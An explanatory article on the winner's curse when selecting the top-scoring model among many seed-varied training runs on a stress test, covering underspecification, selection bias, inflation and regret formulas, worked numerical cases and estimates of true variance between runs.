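# The winner's curse when choosing the best of many trained models on a stress test

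## What is the winner's curse in choosing among trained models?

The winner's curse in model selection is the tendency of the highest score among several trained models to overstate how good that model is. It occurs when a team trains many copies of a model, runs them all on the same finite test and deploys the one that scores highest. Each score reflects both the model's quality and its luck with the particular test items, and the highest of many scores usually includes a good deal of luck. That luck does not carry over to new items of the same kind, so the model usually scores lower on them.

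The copies, called *candidates*, come from one pipeline, meaning they share an architecture, a training dataset and a training procedure. They differ only in something arbitrary, typically the random seed, a number that fixes the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Before training, nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another, and the finished candidates tend to perform similarly on ordinary test data. A team might still want to choose among them because they can behave differently in use.

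### Underspecified pipelines and stress tests

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a pipeline *underspecified* when it can return many predictors (trained models) with equally or almost equally strong held-out performance in the training domain. Held-out performance is a model's score on examples that come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe the problem as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and the ones their pipeline enforces. For example, a clinic may need a model that reads retinal photographs from any camera. If the pipeline checks accuracy only on the cameras in the training data, the random seed can affect how well the model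 reads photographs from a new camera.

In a more familiar kind of failure, every model learns the same mistake from the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they thought cancerous. A new seed would probably not fix this, since using the ink improves accuracy on such data. Choosing among seeds can help only if different seeds produce models that behave differently.

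To detect such differences the same researchers used *stress tests*, evaluations on inputs chosen to probe behaviour that ordinary held-out data do not check. They describe three kinds:

- A stratified test splits an ordinary test set into groups and compares the scores. The researchers split a set of clinical skin photographs by skin type and measured the accuracy of ten candidates within each type.
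- A shifted test takes its items from a distribution that differs from the training distribution in a specific way. ImageNet-C, for example, is a copy of a standard photograph benchmark with corruptions such as pixelation or simulated snow.
- A contrastive test changes an individual input and checks whether the output changes when it should not. For models that rate how similar two sentences are, the researchers compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and then with "a man is walking". A consistent gap between the two ratings points to a learned association between the profession and a gender.

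The finite collection of items on which a team runs such a test is its *stress set*.

Ordinary test data are a poor way to choose among the candidates, because the candidates perform almost equally well on them. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different seeds. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On some of the corrupted photographs, the spread was more than ten times as wide. A copy's rank on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its rank on the corrupted ones, since the confidence intervals for the correlations all included zero. The link was stronger for language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their ordinary accuracy had a rank correlation of about 0.4 with their accuracy on misspelled text, which helps somewhat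 in choosing a model but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, found much the same with medical images. They trained 50 models for each combination of dataset and architecture, varying only the starting weights of the last layer. Of the 1,000 models in their main experiments, only two differed significantly from the best model in their group. Models that did well on the validation data often did badly on the test data, and vice versa. These results don't prove that the models are equal, since real differences could easily go undetected in the smaller datasets, but a team with only these scores still cannot tell which model to prefer.

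D'Amour and colleagues conclude that resolving underspecification requires additional criteria for choosing among the near-equal predictors. The most direct way to apply one is to score every candidate on a stress test and keep the best. Some practitioners already train many seeds and choose one, at least using validation data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a team that trained each of its probes (small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations) with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss.

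### Observed scores, true scores and luck

A candidate's *observed score* is what it gets on the stress set used. Its *true score* is what it would get on unlimited items drawn in the same way. If the team had chosen one candidate before testing, its observed score would be too high on some stress sets and too low on others, but the average error would be zero.

Suppose a team tests 50 candidates, each with a true score of exactly 80%, on 500 randomly drawn items. On average, a candidate gets 400 right. One gets 409 because the draw happened to include more of the items it handles well, and another gets 391. The candidate that comes top, or ties for top, will be one for which the draw went well. The team sees a score above 80% and expects that performance in use, though the model is no better than the other 49.

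The team scored the candidates correctly, and each of the 50 scores was unbiased on its own. Keeping only the highest score introduces an error that statisticians call *selection bias*. The candidate with the highest observed score is the *winner*, and its observed score minus its true score is the *inflation*.

The candidates need not be equal for this to happen. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that covers any mix of qualities. Let W be the winner and B the candidate with the highest true score (they may be the same one). W's observed score is at least as high as B's, because W won. W's true score is no higher than B's, because B is the best. It follows that

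observed(W) − true(W) ≥ observed(B) − true(B).

B is the model with the highest true score, whatever it scores on this stress set, so the right-hand side averages zero over many stress sets. The left-hand side, the inflation, therefore averages zero or more. The proof requires the scores to be unbiased, but they need not be independent or normally distributed. Because the result is about averages, a particular winner can still have bad luck and score below its true level. The average inflation depends on the number of candidates, the number of items and how much the candidates truly differ.

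If the team scores the winner from the equal-quality example again on 500 new items, it will get 80% on average, like all the other candidates. Its first score was 80% plus good luck, and its second is 80% plus new luck, which is about as likely to be bad as good. This is *regression to the mean*, and it occurs even though the model has not changed. Where candidates do differ in quality, the winner tends to be better than average, so its score falls only part of the way back to the group average.

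How much of a model's lead carries over to a second test set can vary widely. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared models trained with different random seeds on two test sets, measuring how often each model's output provably withstands small changes to its input. Among classifiers of handwritten digits, the "lucky" seeds kept their lead, and the correlation between scores on the two sets was at least 96.6%. Among classifiers of Mars frost images, the correlation was weak, so a high score on the first set was a poor guide to the score on the second.

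The same pattern appears in public policy. SciTechDaily describes a job-training programme in San Jose whose participants earned about $6,500 a year more than their peers. When researchers from the US Department of Labor tried it in 12 other cities, the gain did not recur. This example is less clear-cut than the model case, because the other cities may have differed from San Jose in ways that affected the result. Retesting the chosen model on new stress items drawn in the same way as the old ones avoids this problem.

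### Three questions that are easy to confuse

After choosing the model with the highest stress-set score, a team might ask how overstated that score is, how much better the model is than an average candidate, or how far it falls short of the best candidate. These questions can have quite different answers. Suppose three candidates have true scores of 76%, 81% and 83%, which average 80%, and score 77%, 85% and 82% on the stress set. The team picks the second candidate, whose score is overstated by 4 percentage points. Its true score is 1 point above the average and 2 points below the best.

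| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How overstated is the winner's score? (*inflation*) | 85 − 81 | 4 points |
| How much better is the winner than an average candidate? (*true gain*) | 81 − 80 | 1 point |
| How far short of the best candidate is it? (*regret*) | 83 − 81 | 2 points |

The winner's score is 5 points above the candidates' average quality, but 4 of those points are inflation and only 1 is a real improvement.

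*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) draws a similar distinction for randomised experiments in which a firm deploys the best-performing treatment. Besides inflation and regret, it defines a third quantity, the winner's observed score minus the true score of the best option, which is 85 − 83 = 2 points here. Inflation minus this quantity always equals regret (4 − 2 = 2). The paper also finds that a method can do well on one target and badly on another. In its simulations with small real differences between treatments, the uncorrected results were best for choosing which treatment to deploy but needed correction to forecast how it would perform. The framework leaves out the gain over an average candidate, which a team needs to know to judge whether training 50 copies was worthwhile.

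When the candidates are identical in quality, the winner's score is inflated, but the true gain and the regret are both zero. The team loses nothing by picking the top scorer, though it would do just as well by picking a seed at random. Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, makes the general point that the curse lies in an over-optimistic estimate and not in a bad decision. Deploying the top scorer can therefore be sensible even when its score shouldn't be quoted as a forecast.

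The Gemini probes illustrate the other two questions. The researchers compared their chosen seed with the seed of median validation loss, using test data that had played no part in the choice. Choosing the seed gave a real but small gain. Across architectures, it lowered test loss by 0.008 on average, with a median of 0.003, while the gap between the best architecture and a simple baseline was 0.039. The researchers also note that the best seed on the test set was often much better than the one they had chosen. This measured regret overstates the true regret on average, because the best seed on the test set is the winner of 100 noisy scores and so is itself subject to the winner's curse.

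### Where the idea comes from

The term comes from the oil industry. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Edward Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell of Atlantic Richfield (Arco) coined it in a 1971 paper on competitive bidding. Their job was to prevent a repeat of a sale at which Arco won every lease it bid on, which strained its budget for a couple of years. They reasoned that the company with the highest estimate of a tract's value tends to win it, so winning estimates tend to be too high even if the industry's estimates are right on average. A model in the 1975 paper *On Competitive Bidding* supported this hypothesis and showed that it holds much more generally. Thaler (1988) offers a classroom version in which students bid on a jar of coins. The average bid will very probably be below the jar's value and the winning bid above it.

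An oil tract auction closely matches the case of the 50 identical candidates, because the tract has one true value and many noisy estimates. The curse can also occur without rival bidders. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied a single decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. They used Harrison and March's (1984) idea of "postdecision surprise", the difference between an option's actual value and its estimated value, and showed that the average surprise is a disappointment even when the estimates are unbiased. In their simplest example, which Ben-Haim reproduces, three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of one, yet the highest estimate averages 0.85. A team choosing among seeds is in the same position, with the candidates as options and a stress set supplying the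 estimates.

### A worked case: 50 candidates and 500 items

The following invented case has realistic proportions. A team trains its candidates, scores them all on one stress set and deploys the winner.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Candidates, differing only by seed | 50 |
| Stress items, drawn independently | 500 |
| Average true score | 80% |
| Standard deviation of true scores (*true spread*) | 1 percentage point |
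| Items on which any two candidates differ in correctness | 20% |

If the true scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the candidates lie between 79% and 81%. A spread of 1 point is in line with published results. D'Amour and colleagues observed standard deviations of 0.2 to 2.4 points for ResNet-50 across their image stress tests, and *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) gives medians of 1.2 and 2.3 points for two other image datasets.

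In the last row of the table, any two candidates differ on about 100 of the 500 items, meaning that one gets the item right and the other gets it wrong. Two candidates with true scores of 80% and unrelated mistakes would differ on 32% of items (0.8 × 0.2, counted twice). These candidates differ on only 20%, so about half of the items that one gets wrong are items the other gets wrong too. An unusually hard stress set therefore lowers both scores and does little to change which one is higher, so the luck that decides the winner comes from the items on which the candidates differ.

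## How large is the inflation, and what does it depend on?

In the worked case of 50 candidates and 500 items, the winner's observed score averages about 3.9 points above the group mean, of which about 1.3 are a real advantage and 2.6 are inflation. These figures come from a standard model of selection under noise, which assumes that true scores and errors are both normally distributed. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the same formulas for a related problem, in which a language model rewrites its own instructions several times and a program keeps the version that scores best on a small test.

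### The parts of an observed score

The model splits each candidate's score into three parts:

observed score = true score + shared error + own error.

The *shared error* is the effect of an unusually hard or easy stress set, which moves every candidate's score by the same amount. The *own error* is one candidate's luck with the items.

In the worked case, a candidate with a true score of 80% gets a random item right with probability 0.8, so its result on one item has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Averaging over 500 independent items divides the variance by 500, so the standard error of the candidate's measured score is the square root of 0.16/500, or 1.8 percentage points. This total includes both the shared error and the candidate's own error.

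Subtracting one candidate's results from another's, item by item, separates the shared error from each candidate's own error, because the shared error cancels. The difference is +1 or −1 on the 20% of items that only one of the two gets right and 0 on the rest, so its variance is about 0.2 per item. (The exact value is 0.2 minus the square of the gap between the two true scores, which is negligible here.) The two candidates' own errors contribute equally to this variance, so each has a variance of about 0.1 per item.

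| Part of the error | Variance per item | Standard deviation on 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error | 0.06 | 1.1 points |
| Own error | 0.10 | 1.4 points |
| Total | 0.16 | 1.8 points |

The shared error doesn't affect which candidate wins. If the stress set is fresh, meaning its items played no part in building the candidates, the shared error also adds no bias to the winner's score on average, because easy and hard draws balance out over many fresh sets. But on any one set, it typically moves all the scores by about a point, which makes the winner's true level more uncertain.

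Hu and Tang point out that reusing a stress set can upset this balance. If a team has spent months adjusting its training recipe to do well on the same 500 items, all 50 candidates may score too high. The formulas below don't account for this bias.

### How far ahead the winner finishes

The true scores in the worked case have a standard deviation of 1 point and therefore a variance of 1. The own errors have a standard deviation of 1.4 points and a variance of 2. If the two are independent, the observed scores vary around their average with a variance of 1 + 2 = 3, or a standard deviation of 1.73 points. The *reliability* of the scores is the share of this variance that comes from true differences:

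reliability = true spread² / (true spread² + own-error variance) = 1 / (1 + 2) = 1/3.

The winner's lead also depends on how extreme the highest of 50 scores tends to be. Let κ be the expected value of the highest of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A given draw is the highest when the other K − 1 all fall below it, so

κ = K × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(K−1) dx,

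where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. A few lines of code can evaluate this integral. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, provides such code and a table of the expected distance between the highest and lowest draws. Because the bell curve is symmetric, κ is half that distance: 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.25 for 50 and 2.51 for 100. A common shortcut, √(2 ln K), gives 2.80 for 50 candidates, which is about a quarter too high. Hu and Tang warn that it holds only for large K.

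The winner's average lead over the group is therefore 1.73 × 2.25 = 3.9 points.

Reliability determines how much of that lead is real. If the whole exercise were repeated many times, the candidates that scored 3 points above their group would include more ordinary candidates with good luck than excellent candidates with ordinary luck, because ordinary candidates are more common. Under the normal model, the average true advantage of these high scorers is exactly the reliability times the observed advantage, or 1 point. The same rule applies to the winner because the team chose it from the observed scores alone, so winning adds no information about its quality beyond those scores.

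This gives the three formulas of the model:

- observed lead = κ × √(true spread² + own-error variance) = 3.9 points
- true gain = reliability × observed lead = 1.3 points
- inflation = (1 − reliability) × observed lead = 2.6 points

The formula for true gain is the breeder's equation from genetics, which predicts how much of the selected parents' superiority will reappear in their offspring.

On average, the winner has an observed score of 83.9% and a true score of 81.3%. The best of the 50 candidates has an average true score of 82.2%, so the team's choice is about 1 point worse than the best model it trained. The team gets 58% of the available improvement. This fraction equals the square root of the reliability, whatever the number of candidates.

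### More items and more candidates

Increasing the stress set from 500 to 5,000 items cuts the own-error variance from 2 to 0.2 and raises reliability to 1/1.2, or 0.83. The winner's observed lead shrinks to 2.5 points, but its true lead grows to 2.1, so the larger set selects a better model. Only the remaining 0.4 points are inflation.

The table gives the average true gain and the average inflation, in percentage points, for other sizes. The true spread stays at 1 point and the disagreement rate at 20%.

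| Stress items | Reliability | 10 candidates: gain / inflation | 50 candidates: gain / inflation | 100 candidates: gain / inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.5 / 4.6 | 0.7 / 6.8 | 0.8 / 7.6 |
| 500 | 0.33 | 0.9 / 1.8 | 1.3 / 2.6 | 1.4 / 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.1 / 1.1 | 1.6 / 1.6 | 1.8 / 1.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.83 | 1.4 / 0.3 | 2.1 / 0.4 | 2.3 / 0.5 |

The number of candidates enters the formulas only through κ, which grows slowly. Going from 10 candidates to 100 multiplies both the true gain and the inflation by about 1.6. The ratio of inflation to true gain stays the same, because it equals the own-error variance divided by the square of the true spread. With 500 items, that ratio is 2.

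McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, checked this growth in a simulation. They compared regression models that were no better than a simple baseline and recorded how far the best-looking one appeared to beat it. The apparent improvement rose quickly up to about 10 models and slowly after that. Its average over 100 simulated datasets closely matched the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by an approximation to κ, which has the same form as the formula for the observed lead. Their approximation is deliberately high, giving 2.33 for 50 models where the exact value is 2.25.

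Three settings in the table each take 50,000 model runs: 100 candidates on 500 items, 50 on 1,000, and 10 on 5,000. Their true gains are 1.4, 1.6 and 1.4 points, and the inflation is 2.9, 1.6 and 0.3 points. A team with plenty of stress items could therefore train 10 candidates instead of 100 and gain about as much, with a far more accurate winning score.

Inflation is also smaller when the candidates' true scores differ more. With 50 candidates and 500 items, it averages 3.2 points if all candidates are equally good, 2.6 points if the true spread is 1 point and 1.8 points if it is 2. Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, which fixes wrong figures caused by an error in their original simulation, also shows that expected disappointment falls as the options' true values move apart.

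For a given amount of noise, the average inflation is largest when all candidates are equally good, because the luckiest one then always wins. When candidates differ in quality, a better one sometimes beats a luckier one, and the winner's error can never exceed the largest error in the group. The true spread in quality is hard to estimate from one set of noisy scores, so a team that doesn't know it can use the equal-quality figure as an upper limit on the average inflation.

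### How the inflation builds up

Suppose a team scores its candidates one item at a time and keeps a running count of each one's correct answers. The winner's luck is the number of correct answers it has beyond what its true score predicts. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) shows how this surplus accumulates when all the candidates have the same true score.

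Each new item has a *selection premium*, the expected increase in the leading surplus from re-picking the leader after that item. The premium is highest when all the candidates are tied, because any of them could move ahead. It is zero when the leader is so far ahead that one item cannot displace it. The winner's expected surplus is exactly the sum of these premiums.

With many items, the first fraction *a* of them produces about √*a* of the total surplus, so the first quarter produces about half. The theorem requires independent items from a single source and a fixed number of candidates with equal true scores. It also requires finite variance, which right-or-wrong scoring always has. If the item results were normally distributed, the square-root rule would hold for any number of items.

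The rule applies to the number of correct answers, not the percentage. If all 50 candidates in the worked case had true scores of 80%, the winner's surplus would average about 8 answers on 125 items (6.4 percentage points) and 16 on 500 (3.2 points). Quadrupling the number of items therefore halves the inflation of the reported accuracy.

The order of the items is arbitrary, so the early ones aren't worse than the later ones. De la Pena and colleagues also suggest that the bias builds up mainly over roughly the first √n of n items and then effectively stops, but this does not follow from their theorem. For 500 items, √n is about 22, and the first 22 items produce only √(22/500), or 21%, of the surplus.

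When the candidates truly differ, the surplus levels off as the stress set grows, because the better ones eventually outscore the rest. In the worked case, the normal model gives an average surplus of 13 answers after 500 items and 21 after 5,000, and the average never exceeds 23. Increasing the stress set tenfold therefore cuts the inflation by a factor of 6, from 2.6 to 0.4 points. If the candidates were equally good, the same increase would cut it by a factor of only about 3.

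De la Pena and colleagues also prove that the bias is never larger when the candidates' true scores differ than when they are equal. They define bias as the winner's observed score minus the true score of the *best* candidate, which Berman and colleagues distinguish from inflation. This bias averages 1.6 points in the worked case.

### Why the top scorer is still the best guess

Even when two-thirds of the winner's lead over the average is luck, the team should usually deploy the winner. The statistical model multiplies every candidate's distance from the average by the same reliability, here one-third, which pulls the scores towards the average without changing their order. Suppose the group averages 80% and the top two candidates score 84% and 83%. Their expected true scores are 81.3% and 81.0%. The top scorer is still the better choice, but it has only a 61% chance of being truly better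 than the runner-up.

Hu and Tang prove that if the true scores come from one normal distribution and the candidates' own errors all have the same variance, the candidate with the highest observed score also has the highest expected true score. The shared error doesn't affect this result.

The decision is different if the alternative is a model already in use. Suppose that model has a known true score of 81%, the new candidates average 80%, the reliability is 1/3, and the shared error is negligible. A new candidate that scores 82% has an expected true score of only 80.7%, so the team should keep the old model. A candidate would have to score above 83% to justify the switch. Hu and Tang derive this kind of threshold and show that it rises when most candidates are worse than the current model and when candidates differ little compared with the noise.

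A biased score can still be a good basis for choosing a model. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, point out that a selection method is perfect if a higher estimate always means higher true performance, even if all the estimates are too high or too low. They compare two imaginary methods. The first is right on average but varies so much between datasets that its top-ranked model is often far from the best. The second misjudges most models but varies little, and it is more likely to pick a good one.

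In the worked case, the team could draw 500 separate stress-test items for each candidate instead of giving them all the same 500. Every score would still be unbiased, but some candidates would get easier items than others. The shared error would therefore become part of each candidate's own error, raising its variance from 2 to 3.2. The true gain would fall from 1.3 to 1.1 points, and the inflation would rise from 2.6 to 3.5. Using the same items for every candidate is better because it reduces the noise in the comparison, even though it doesn't make any individual score more accurate.

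Piironen and Vehtari also observe that comparing more models increases overfitting in selection, by which they mean choosing a worse model than the best available because of noise. This is consistent with the table, where more candidates always bring a larger true gain, because the best candidate's true gain grows faster than the winner's. Going from 10 candidates to 100 on 500 items raises the winner's average true gain from 0.9 to 1.4 points, but its shortfall from the best candidate also grows, from 0.7 to 1.1 points.

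### Heavy tails

Each model's own error comes from averaging hundreds of right-or-wrong results, so it will be close to normally distributed. The true scores may not be, because a few seeds may turn out much worse or better than the rest and give the distribution a heavy tail.

Suppose 49 candidates are equally good and one is a failure, 7.1 points below them. The standard deviation of the true scores is still 1 point, so the formulas still predict a true gain of 1.3 points and inflation of 2.6. But the winner will almost certainly be one of the 49 equal candidates, which are only 0.1 points better than the group average, and its score will be inflated by about 3.2 points. The failed candidate accounts for all the true variance, but any sensible rule would reject it. Hu and Tang saw this effect in their experiments, where a few disastrous rewrites caused the normal formula to overstate reliability.

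If the odd one out is 7.1 points *better* than the rest, the true spread is again 1 point, but the error goes the other way. That candidate nearly always wins, with a true gain of about 7 points and almost no inflation. A team should therefore look at the shape of the distribution, especially its upper end, as well as its standard deviation.

To handle this, McLatchie and Vehtari estimate the spread from only the upper half of the scores, because the winner comes from there. They also fit a curve to the upper tail to check whether it is so heavy that the variance might be infinite. If it might be, they recommend slower methods that rely less on the normal model. The check needs at least 10 models. Accuracy lies between 0% and 100%, so its variance cannot be infinite, and the check is more useful for unbounded scores such as the log scores in their paper. For accuracy, plotting the candidates'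 scores is a simpler way to spot outliers.

### Unequal noise

The argument for choosing the top scorer assumes that every candidate's score is equally noisy. This is roughly true when candidates from one pipeline answer the same items, although the noise varies somewhat with how often each one disagrees with the others. The assumption fails if the team drops weak candidates early and tests the rest on more items.

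Suppose candidate A leads the group average by 3.5 points on 500 items, while candidate B leads it by 2 points on 5,000. A's score has a reliability of 1/3, so its expected true lead is 1.2 points. B's has a reliability of 0.83, so its expected true lead is 1.7 points, which makes B the better choice despite its lower score. When candidates are tested on different numbers of items, a team should rank them by their shrunken scores, meaning scores pulled towards the average according to their reliability.

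A language model that samples its responses may get an item right on one run and wrong on the next, which adds further noise. Hu and Tang note that this variation increases the winner's curse to the extent that it differs between candidates. Running each item several times and averaging the results would reduce this noise, but not the noise from which items happen to be in the test.

### Scores based on the worst subgroup

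In a stratified stress test, a team may score each candidate by its lowest subgroup accuracy. This score can be much noisier than overall accuracy because it is calculated from only a fraction of the items.

Suppose the 500 items form ten subgroups of 50, and one subgroup is clearly the hardest for every candidate. If the candidates still disagree on 20% of its items, each candidate's own error on that subgroup has a standard deviation of 4.5 points. With a true spread of 1 point, reliability is below 0.05, and choosing the best of 50 candidates yields a true gain of 0.5 points and inflation of 9.8 points. Seeds may differ more on a hard subgroup than overall. A true spread of 3 points would raise the true gain to 3.8 points, but the inflation would still be 8.4 points.

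If no subgroup is clearly the hardest, the winner's score can be too low instead of too high. Taking the lowest of ten noisy accuracies favours bad luck, just as taking the highest of 50 scores favours good luck. A candidate with a true accuracy of 80% in every subgroup will score about 71% on its worst one, on average, because it is likely to do badly by chance on at least one of the ten sets of 50 items. The chance that any of the 50 candidates gets above 80% in all ten subgroups is less than 5%, so even the luckiest candidate's score will usually be too low.

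The proof that average inflation is never negative requires each candidate's score to be unbiased before selection, so it doesn't apply to worst-subgroup accuracy. A team using this measure can't assume that its winner's score is too high, and a standard correction that lowers the score could make it less accurate. To tell whether it is too high, the team would need to know how many items each subgroup contains and how far apart the subgroups' true accuracies are.

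## How much do training runs truly differ on a stress test?

On ordinary test data, well-trained runs of one pipeline have almost the same true score. On stress tests their true scores usually differ more, but the spread varies widely. It is about a quarter of a percentage point in one carefully measured case and at least 16 points in another. Choosing the top scorer helps only to the extent that the runs' true scores differ.

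Nobody can observe a model's true score directly, but *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) shows how to estimate how much true scores vary from a table of right and wrong answers. Any team that has scored its candidates already has this table.

### Separating true differences from luck

Suppose many candidates answer the same n items. If a share p of them gets an item right, that item has a variance of p(1 − p) across candidates. The variance is largest when half the candidates get the item right and zero when they all do or all don't. Jordan proves that, averaged over possible test sets,

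variance of observed scores = (1 − 1/n) × variance of true scores + (1/n) × average item variance.

The second term is chance variation from testing on a finite number of items, and it shrinks as that number grows. In the worked example, the first term is about 1 squared percentage point and the second is 2.

Rearranging the formula gives Jordan's estimator:

estimated true variance = n/(n − 1) × (variance of observed scores − sum of item variances / n²).

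The estimator is unbiased, so its average over many test sets equals the true variance. The estimator also equals the average covariance between two different items, which measures whether the candidates that get one item right tend to get the other right too. If success on one item is unrelated to success on any other, the candidates are equally good and their scores differ only by chance. The pairwise version in Jordan's appendix is, as printed, twice as large as it should be because it counts each pair twice.

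Here are invented results for four candidates on two separate sets of four items.

| Candidate | First set, items 1–4 | Second set, items 1–4 | Score on each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ | 75% |
| B | ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ | 75% |
| C | ✗ ✗ ✓ ✗ | ✓ ✗ ✗ ✗ | 25% |
| D | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✓ | ✓ ✗ ✗ ✗ | 25% |

The scores are the same on both sets. Their variance is 4 × 0.25² / 3 = 0.083. The divisor is 3 rather than 4 because the four candidates are a sample.

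- On the first set, two of the four candidates get each item right, so every item has a variance of 4 × 0.5² / 3 = 0.333. The four variances add up to 1.333, and dividing by 4² gives 0.083. The estimated true variance is 4/3 × (0.083 − 0.083) = 0.
- On the second set, all the candidates agree on items 1 and 4, so only items 2 and 3 have any variance. The sum is 0.667, and dividing by 16 gives 0.042. The estimated true variance is 4/3 × (0.083 − 0.042) = 0.056, which is a true spread of 24 points.

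The same four scores are therefore consistent with no real differences on the first set and large ones on the second. On the second set, A and B pass both of the items on which the runs differ. On the first, they also pass items 1 and 2, but every run that passes item 3 fails item 4, and the two patterns cancel out.

Four items are far too few for a real estimate of the true variance, and the estimate can even be negative by chance. With 50 candidates and 500 items, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.6 when the true variance is 1, so a team could easily estimate its true spread as 0.6 points or 1.3 points. Jordan used between 1,000 and 60,000 runs per experiment, so he could measure much smaller spreads.

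### Ordinary test data

Jordan's largest experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images. Jordan trained a nine-layer image classifier on it 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. At the longest, 64 passes through the data, the runs averaged 94.42% accuracy, and the best run was 1.4 percentage points above the worst.

To test whether the high-scoring runs were better models, Jordan split the test images into two halves. The run with the highest score on the first half was no better than average on the second. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average by only 0.02 points on the second. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, those runs had beaten the average by about a quarter of a point on the first half, so less than a tenth of their lead carried over.

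The explanation is that each run's errors on different images were nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two successes were unrelated, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. If errors were independent across all the images, the scores would have a standard deviation of 0.145 points, compared with 0.149 in the data. From this small difference, Jordan estimates a true standard deviation of 0.033 points.

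The table gives Jordan's figures for ordinary test data, in percentage points. The last column is the squared ratio of true spread to observed spread.

| Model and task | Observed spread | Estimated true spread | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier, 64 passes | 0.149 | 0.033 | 0.05 |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | 0.118 | 0.034 | 0.08 |
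| BERT-base on MRPC | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| BERT-large on MRPC | 2.24 | 2.08 | 0.86 |

Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an early language model, 1,000 times each on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Every run of a given size started from the same general-purpose pretrained model and trained it further on this task. The BERT-base runs that scored in the top 15% on the 407 validation items beat the average run by only 0.09 points on the test items. With BERT-large, runs that did well on the validation items also tended to do well on the test items.

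The two high reliabilities come from pipelines that trained too briefly or unstably. A team that looks only at observed scores can miss such a problem. When Jordan doubled the learning rate of the CIFAR-10 classifier from 0.5 to 1.0, the observed spread rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated true variance rose fivefold and average accuracy fell. In such a case, repairing the training may be better than searching for a good seed.

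For tasks with two possible answers, Jordan shows that the variance from luck can be predicted in advance as about the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of items. With 20% errors and 500 items, this gives a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the same as in the worked case. The formula assumes that the runs are collectively calibrated. For example, among the images that 30% of runs label "cat", about 30% must really be cats. If the runs are calibrated, the rate at which two runs give different answers also equals their error rate. These rates were far apart on ObjectNet, a stress test made of photographs of objects in varied settings. D'Amour and colleagues report that ResNet-50 models misclassified 74% of the images, but that two models gave different answers on only 51%. On a stress set, a team should therefore calculate the item variances from its own results.

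### Shifted test data

Jordan also scored the 1,000 ResNet-18 models on four other image sets. One of them, ImageNet-V2, is a newer collection intended to match the original photographs. The other three were designed to differ from the training data.

| Test set | Estimated true spread |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 points |
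| ImageNet-R | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 points |

The true variance on ImageNet-Sketch is 57 times that on the ordinary validation set. Jordan says that the reason for this is unknown.

These differences are real but small. If the candidates in the worked case had a true spread of 0.257 points instead of 1, the winner would be only 0.1 points better than average, and its score would be inflated by 3.1 points.

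D'Amour and colleagues used a different method on ObjectNet and reached the same conclusion. They compared the spread of their 50 ResNet-50 scores with the spread expected if errors fell randomly among the models. The probability that luck alone would produce a spread as wide as the one on ObjectNet was 0.002. On the ordinary ImageNet photographs it was 0.203, so luck could explain the spread there.

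On heavily pixelated photographs, the same models averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The set has 50,000 images, so luck could contribute a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points, and no formal test is needed to show that the models truly differ.

Their stratified test of skin-condition classifiers gave weaker evidence. The accuracy of ten models varied more within some skin types than it did overall, but smaller groups of images also produce noisier scores, so the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels to create random groups of the same sizes. For skin type II, with 437 images, 29% of the random groups showed at least as much variation as the real one. The results for types III and V were also consistent with luck. For type IV, with 798 images, only 3% of the random groups varied as much. With four tests, a single result of 3% is only a hint of a true difference,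 and the researchers call these results exploratory.

A model that does well on one stress test may not do well on another. Among Jordan's five image sets, only the scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many sketch-like pictures, were noticeably correlated (R² = 0.14). For every other pair, R² was below 0.01. D'Amour and colleagues also found mostly weak correlations between language stress tests, except for some pairs that tested for the same weakness. Noise in the scores lowers such correlations somewhat, but a team that picks a model for its handling of sketches still shouldn't expect it to handle unusual backgrounds better than the other models do.

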